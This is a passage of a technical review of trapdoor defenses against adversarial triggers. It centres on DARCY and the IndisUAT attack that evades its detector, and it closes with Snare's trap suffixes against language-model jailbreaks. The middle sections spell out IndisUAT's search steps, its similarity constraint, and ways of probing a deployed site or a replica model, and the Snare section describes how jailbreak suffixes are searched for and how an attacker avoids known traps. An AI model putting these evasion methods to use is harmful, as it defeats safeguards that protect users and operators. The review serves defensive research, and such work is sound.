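Le and colleagues report this test only for MR and SJ, but say the other datasets showed similar patterns. With one trapdoor per label, the average TPR fell to nearly zero. It was about 90% in most cases with five trapdoors and above 98% with ten.

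An invented example shows why the number of trapdoors matters. A defender protects the positive label with the trapdoors "queen", "gambit", "bishop", "rook" and "castle". Each gives the attacker a loss of about 0.02, while the best natural trigger, "charming", gives 0.11. The attacker's ten searches all end at "queen" or "gambit", so the surrogate detector learns to flag only those two. The next search avoids them and ends at "bishop", which has the lowest loss of the remaining words, and the real detector flags it. If "queen" had been the only trapdoor, the search would have ended at "charming", which the real detector never learned to recognize.

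In the experiments, the detector's AUC held up as the number of searches increased, even though more searches should reveal more trapdoors. Le and colleagues explain that the trigger search usually ends at the same few trapdoors, whatever words it starts from. They contrast this with images, where repeated attacks can reveal the trapdoors. They leave open whether the behavior extends to other models and datasets.

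This protection relies on a limitation of the search that an attacker might be able to remove. For instance, the attacker could forbid every word that earlier searches found, so each new search would have to find a different one. In the example, a third search would then find "bishop", and two more would find "rook" and "castle". Le and colleagues do not report testing this.

For convolutional classifiers, the attacker found a much smaller share of the trapdoors when the defender chose them by greedy search instead of at random. With enough trapdoors, though, the two methods had about the same true positive rate.

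The advanced adaptive attacker uses the surrogate detector and also skips the best candidates. With up to five trapdoors, increasing the number of skipped words from one to ten lowered the TPR by as much as 20%. Greedy trapdoors were much more robust than random ones, especially with three or fewer trapdoors. With 15 trapdoors, skipping up to ten words no longer helped the attacker.

Le and colleagues then let the attacker skip up to 30 of the search's 40 candidates. Convolutional classifiers were the most vulnerable to this. Le and colleagues conclude that 30 trapdoors per label will "guarantee" a robust defense, but the experiments show only that 30 were enough against this search on two datasets.

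Planting 30 trapdoors per label may also cause more false positives and lower accuracy. AG News has four labels, so it would need 120 trapdoors, and its convolutional classifier already had an FPR of 11% with five per label. The paper's tables include clean F1 only for one and five trapdoors. Peng and colleagues measured a large loss of accuracy with 50, so a defender who plants 30 would need to check how much accuracy remains.

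### Access to the real detector

The oracle attacker has access to both the classifier and the detector, so it can include the detector in its search, as in the combined objective based on Carlini and Wagner's penalty. Detection became much worse regardless of the number of trapdoors, though using five trapdoors instead of one made the drop smaller for convolutional classifiers. Le and colleagues conclude that access to the detector is the key to strong attacks on this kind of defense.

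More trapdoors help against an attacker who guesses, because each one the attacker misses can still catch the next search. They help much less against an attacker with the detector, who does not need to know where the trapdoors are. In the example, the real detector rejects "queen", "gambit", "bishop", "rook" and "castle" as soon as the search tries them, and the search ends at "charming". With 50 trapdoors, the detector would reject more candidates, but the attacker needs only one natural trigger that it does not flag.

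Extra trapdoors could still help if they also train the detector to recognize some natural triggers. DARCY's greedy search favors words that already push texts toward the protected label, so a natural trigger may affect the classifier in a similar way to a trapdoor. This might explain the improvement for convolutional classifiers. But the detector cannot flag every word that pushes a text toward "positive" without also flagging ordinary favorable reviews.

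Whether the oracle scenario is realistic depends on how an attacker gets the classifier. In four of the other five scenarios, the attacker has the classifier's weights but not the detector's. But the defender has to run the two networks together, so an attacker who steals one from the server could probably steal the other. If the defender can keep the detector secret, DARCY's results with ten or more trapdoors are encouraging.

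A website may reveal part of this secret through normal use. An attacker without the real detector's weights can still learn its verdicts by submitting texts and seeing which ones the site blocks. None of the six attackers has this kind of access. The adaptive attacker learns only from the classifier, and the oracle has the whole detector.

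## Triggers searched for to escape DARCY

Le and colleagues found that DARCY works poorly against an attacker who has its detector. In 2024, Peng and colleagues published a full attack of this kind, IndisUAT, short for "indistinguishable universal adversarial triggers". It searches for words that change the classifier's answer while the detector responds much as it does to harmless text. The idea comes from the 2021 image attack that moved the activations of altered images closer to those of ordinary ones.

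### Two conditions for each candidate

IndisUAT keeps the word-swapping search of Wallace and colleagues but changes how it chooses among candidates:

1. Choose a target label, and collect texts with other labels that the detector treats as harmless.
2. Run the detector on these texts and record its outputs.
3. Start from a neutral trigger such as "the the the", and use the classifier's gradient to list promising words for each position.
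4. Try each word. Measure how strongly the resulting trigger misleads the classifier, then run the detector again and calculate the cosine similarity between its new outputs and the recorded ones.
5. Discard every trigger with a similarity below 0.8.
6. Keep the remaining trigger that misleads the classifier most, and repeat with the next batch of texts.

In the notation used for the original search, this amounts to

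$$\min_S \; -\sum_{i:\; y_i \neq L} \log f(S \oplus x_i)_L \quad \text{subject to} \quad \cos\big(g(S \oplus x),\, g(x)\big) \ge 0.8$$

where $g$ now stands for the detector's whole output. An attack that adds a penalty for detection has to balance two goals with a weight $\lambda$. IndisUAT uses a hard limit instead, so a trigger that fools the classifier perfectly still drops out if it changes the detector's output too much. In the paper's example, the search ends at "seek leak zone", which makes the classifier call a positive text negative while the detector's probability of a trigger stays low.

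The formula printed in the paper minimizes the similarity, so anyone who implemented it literally would get the most conspicuous of the permitted triggers. Peng and colleagues explain that triggers with a lower similarity tend to fool the classifier more often, and that the limit keeps the similarity from falling too far. But their algorithm uses the similarity only to discard triggers below the limit, and ranks the rest by their effect on the classifier. The paper's appendix also describes the goal as making the detector's outputs very similar to those for the original texts.

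The effect of a limit of 0.8 depends on the form of the detector's output. Suppose the detector outputs two probabilities per text, one for "harmless" and one for "trigger", and a harmless text gets (1, 0). A triggered text that gets (0.57, 0.43) then has a similarity of about 0.8, so at the limit the trigger probability is just below the 50% at which a detector would normally raise an alarm. If the detector output a single probability per text, the limit would have no effect, because a list of 0.01s for harmless texts and a list of 0.99s for triggered ones point in the same direction and so have a similarity of 1.

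If the two-probability reading is right, some triggers may escape only narrowly, and a defender could catch them by lowering the alarm threshold, though this would also cause more false alarms. The attacker could respond by setting a stricter limit. Peng and colleagues recommend setting it close to 1 when DARCY has more than ten trapdoors per label, because that many trapdoors make the detector much more sensitive.

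### Results against five trapdoors

Peng and colleagues tested three-word triggers on the four datasets that Le and colleagues had used, with DARCY set to five trapdoors. The table shows percentages averaged over at least five runs. Its last column gives the smallest possible share of texts that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. This is 100% minus the sum of the attacked accuracy and the TPR, assuming both rates cover the same texts.

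| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under IndisUAT | TPR, original search | TPR / FPR, IndisUAT | Mislabeled and unflagged, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MR | 75.5 | 0.7 | 99.5 | 1.7 / 3.2 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional, SJ | 86.8 | 12.1 | 99.8 | 9.2 / 10.1 | 78.7 |
| Convolutional, SST | 76.5 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 8.2 / 3.4 | 89.8 |
| Convolutional, AG News | 84.8 | 33.2 | 100.0 | 6.4 / 8.3 | 60.4 |
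| Recurrent, MR | 77.7 | 24.5 | 100.0 | 36.1 / 19.6 | 39.4 |
| Recurrent, SJ | 89.0 | 7.7 | 94.0 | 48.5 / 10.3 | 43.8 |
| Recurrent, SST | 78.3 | 36.9 | 94.3 | 53.5 / 50.9 | 9.6 |
| Recurrent, AG News | 85.9 | 52.6 | 100.0 | 28.6 / 11.6 | 18.8 |
| BERT, MR | 81.1 | 15.5 | 91.7 | 49.8 / 30.5 | 34.7 |
| BERT, SJ | 93.1 | 49.3 | 85.0 | 57.6 / 56.9 | 0 |
| BERT, SST | 80.2 | 0.0 | 89.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 0 |
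| BERT, AG News | 88.0 | 62.7 | 91.1 | 32.4 / 13.1 | 4.9 |

DARCY failed to protect convolutional classifiers. On MR, at least 97.6% of the triggered reviews got a wrong label and the detector missed them. On three of the four datasets, the detector flagged triggered texts slightly less often than harmless ones.

DARCY still gave recurrent classifiers some protection. On MR, at least 39.4% of the triggered reviews fooled the classifier and escaped the detector. The share would be about 48% if the detector were equally likely to flag correctly and incorrectly labeled texts. On SST, the minimum was 9.6%, but this figure is of little use because the classifier mislabels 21.7% of reviews even without a trigger. The detector also flagged half of the harmless SST reviews, so it was close to useless on that dataset regardless of the attack.

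Triggers designed to escape the detector did less damage than those from the original search. The original search cut the recurrent classifiers' accuracy to between 0% and 8.7%, while IndisUAT left it between 7.7% and 52.6%. On AG News, the convolutional classifier still labeled a third of the articles correctly under IndisUAT, compared with none under the original search. The detector therefore helped by keeping the attacker from using the most damaging triggers, even when it rarely caught the ones used instead.

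For BERT, however, IndisUAT cut accuracy much further than the original search on MR and SJ, where the original search had left it at 64.4% and 85.4%. IndisUAT's extra condition cannot make the best available trigger stronger, so the original search must have missed BERT's best triggers. Peng and colleagues' figures for that search therefore understate how vulnerable BERT is.

### False alarms that no trigger can cause

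On SST, the detector for BERT flagged every text, both triggered and harmless. A website using it would block the attacker's texts along with all others, so this result is not an evasion. Peng and colleagues state that IndisUAT lowers BERT's TPR by at least 27.4 points on all datasets, but on SST the TPR rises from 89.4% to 100%. They also state that BERT loses at least 27.3 points of accuracy, but the loss on AG News is 25.3.

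The attack cannot have caused the false alarms either, since harmless texts contain no trigger. When the original search was tested on the same classifier, the false positive rate was 1.6%, though Peng and colleagues may have copied that figure from the DARCY paper. The rate also jumps elsewhere in the results. On BERT, the detector flagged at most 27.5% of harmless texts under the original search, but between 98.9% and 100% on every dataset when Peng and colleagues attacked with TextFooler, TextBugger and a third method that alters each text separately. Something other than the attack must have changed between these tests; perhaps some detectors failed to train properly.

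The results for the convolutional detectors are the most trustworthy, because these detectors clearly worked before IndisUAT defeated them. They caught nearly everything the original search produced and flagged at most 14.3% of harmless texts in any test.

It is harder to say whether a different alarm threshold would have helped, because the AUCs reported for IndisUAT, like those in the DARCY paper, seem to come from yes-or-no outputs.

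The vocabulary may also have favored the attacker. Peng and colleagues let both DARCY and the attack choose from 330,000 words. Of these, 126,000 came from the datasets and the rest were "randomly produced". DARCY's trapdoor search samples 300 words at a time, less than 0.1% of that vocabulary, so its trapdoors may have been worse than those in the original experiments. The attacker could also use many words that the classifier had never seen in training.

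Peng and colleagues also argue that the triggers are hard to detect by meaning. Texts with triggers added had a similarity in meaning to the originals of between 0.85 and 0.93, compared with between 0.74 and 0.83 for trapdoors. But a trigger has three words and DARCY had five trapdoors, so the trapdoors may change the meaning more just because there are more of them. A website checking a submitted text also has no original to compare it with. Triggers such as "wolken mitzi cops" read oddly, and a perplexity filter might remove them, although Peng and colleagues don't report trying one.

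### How much the attacker has to know

IndisUAT's search for a trigger takes both the classifier and the detector as inputs and uses the classifier's gradient to pick candidate words. Peng and colleagues call IndisUAT a black-box attack and write that it needs no access to gradients, but that is true only of using a finished trigger, as with every universal trigger. They also write that IndisUAT transfers to unfamiliar defended models if the attacker has "fully obtained" the detector's information.

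In their transfer experiments, they searched for single-word triggers on ESIM, the recurrent model for sentence pairs, and used them on two other models. On entailment pairs, the triggers cut the other models' accuracy by 84 and 89 points on average. On neutral pairs, one model lost 64 points and the other only 34. None of these models had a detector such as DARCY, so the results don't show whether a trigger can evade a detector that the attacker has never run.

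IndisUAT's attacker is therefore close to the "oracle" in the DARCY paper, who has access to both the classifier and the detector. Peng and colleagues do not mention the oracle. They describe only two earlier attackers on DARCY, one who skips the best candidate triggers and one who trains a substitute detector, and both fail against enough trapdoors. Their central finding, that an attacker with access to the detector can defeat DARCY, confirms what Le and colleagues had already reported. Peng and colleagues add a working method and report both accuracy and detection rates for each of twelve combinations of classifier and dataset.

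IndisUAT also needs less access to the detector than the oracle has, because it uses only the detector's outputs for candidate texts, not its gradient. A website that returned a suspicion score for each submission would give an attacker those outputs without revealing any weights. If the site only accepted or blocked texts, an attacker might replace the similarity with the share of texts accepted, though nobody seems to have tested this.

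Such a search would be conspicuous. With 20 candidate words for each of three positions and 50 texts per candidate, a single pass takes 3,000 submissions, and the search needs several passes. A site could limit how many texts each user submits. The attacker would still need the classifier's gradient, either from stolen weights or a copy trained on the classifier's outputs.

An attacker could avoid the site altogether by training a replica of its protected classifier. Le and colleagues released DARCY's code, so anyone with similar training texts can do this and run IndisUAT on the replica. The replica would have different trapdoors, because DARCY samples its candidate words at random. But the natural triggers come largely from the training data, so one that escapes the replica's detector might also escape the real one. In Le and colleagues' black-box test, triggers found on a copy of the classifier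 were already much harder to detect, which makes this plausible. Neither group reports running IndisUAT on a replica, a test that would show how much a defender gains by keeping the detector secret.

### Adding more trapdoors

A defender could respond by planting more trapdoors, and Le and colleagues had recommended 30 per label against attackers who skip many candidates. When Peng and colleagues increased the number of trapdoors, three-word triggers still got past a detector with 20.

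For BERT, increasing the number of trapdoors from five to 20 reduced the accuracy lost to IndisUAT but worsened the loss of detection. On MR, the accuracy loss shrank from 65.6 to 38.2 points, while the drop in TPR grew from 41.9 to 53.1 points. On SJ, the accuracy loss shrank from 43.8 to 37.8 points, while the drop in TPR grew from 27.4 to 31.9 points.

Large numbers of trapdoors also reduce the classifier's accuracy when there is no attack. Peng and colleagues measured a loss of 34.64 points with 50 trapdoors. Given the clean accuracies in the table, that loss would leave a convolutional classifier 41% to 52% accurate. Guessing gives 50% on MR, SJ and SST, which have two labels each, so a film-review classifier with 50 trapdoors would be useless.

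Fifty is more than Le and colleagues' 30, but the two groups may count trapdoors differently. If Peng and colleagues mean 50 in total, a classifier with two labels has only 25 for each, and the recommended 30 would do at least as much harm. If they mean 50 per label, the loss at 30 is probably smaller. In either case, a defender cannot add trapdoors indefinitely. Peng and colleagues note that the detector also becomes less accurate when the classifier does. The detector uses the output of the classifier's last layer, so it gets worse information when the classifier no longer separates the labels well.

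### Newer trapdoors for text

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published reply from DARCY's developers and no independent replication of IndisUAT. Researchers still study triggers for text classifiers, but Arockiaraj and colleagues, for example, defend their classifier by retraining it. *Let Them Steal* (2026), a paper on language model theft, cites DARCY but wrongly describes it as a way to prove that someone has copied a model.

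The word "honeypot" now also refers to other defenses. *HoneyRoute* (2026) sends suspicious requests to a decoy model, and *HoneyTrap* (2026) gives attackers deceptive replies. Neither relies on planted words that a trigger search would find.

*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the closest relative of DARCY, protects language models instead of classifiers. It defends against jailbreaks in which an attacker adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request so that the model answers it. Attackers often find such a suffix by swapping tokens with the help of gradients, much as the trigger search does. Snare plants 100 trap suffixes in a model through light additional training. If an attacker's suffix contains tokens from the traps, the defender can recognize the attack by looking for those tokens, without a second network.

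One part of the training addresses a weakness in DARCY, which makes its trapdoors attractive end points but does not control the gradient that leads there. Let $G(v)$ be the attacker's estimate of how much the loss would change if token $v$ entered the suffix, so that lower is better. For a trap token $v^*$, Snare adds the loss

$$\Big[\, G(v^*) - \min_{v \neq v^*} G(v) + \delta \,\Big]_+$$

which is zero only when the trap token looks better than every other token by a margin of at least $\delta$. The trap then ranks at the top of the attacker's list of candidates.

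Du and colleagues tested five attacks on three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The average success rate fell from 53% to 1%, but they count a jailbreak as a success only if the suffix contains no trap tokens. About 1,500 attempts produced 124 harmful answers (8%), and the defender could trace 109 of them. One attack accounts for 91 of the traced cases, and for the other four attacks the defender could trace 18 of 33 jailbreaks.

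Most of the protection thus comes from the model becoming harder to jailbreak, whereas DARCY relies on detection and leaves the classifier as easy to fool as before. Some of the improvement may be specific to the test, because Du and colleagues seem to have trained and tested on the same 100 harmful requests, and the training directly discourages harmful answers to them when a trap suffix is present.

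Another test used an attacker who knows every trap token and avoids them all. Snare's detector is only a list of tokens, so this attacker knows as much about it as DARCY's oracle knows about DARCY's detector. The attack failed on all 25 requests tested, even with up to 4,000 search steps instead of the usual 500. But without the defense, it had succeeded on only four of them (16%). Zero successes in 25 attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

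Du and colleagues attribute the failures to a rugged loss surface where the attacker's search gets stuck. That is a warning sign, since a defense can obstruct a gradient-based search and leave working suffixes in place. Two of their results count against that possibility. Suffixes found on the undefended models failed on the defended ones, and an attack that uses random changes instead of gradients succeeded in only about 5% of attempts (15 of about 300), compared with 85% before the defense. However, extra training can make old suffixes useless while new ones still work, and Du and colleagues did not give the random attack the list of traps. They ran their adaptive tests with one gradient-based attack on one model.
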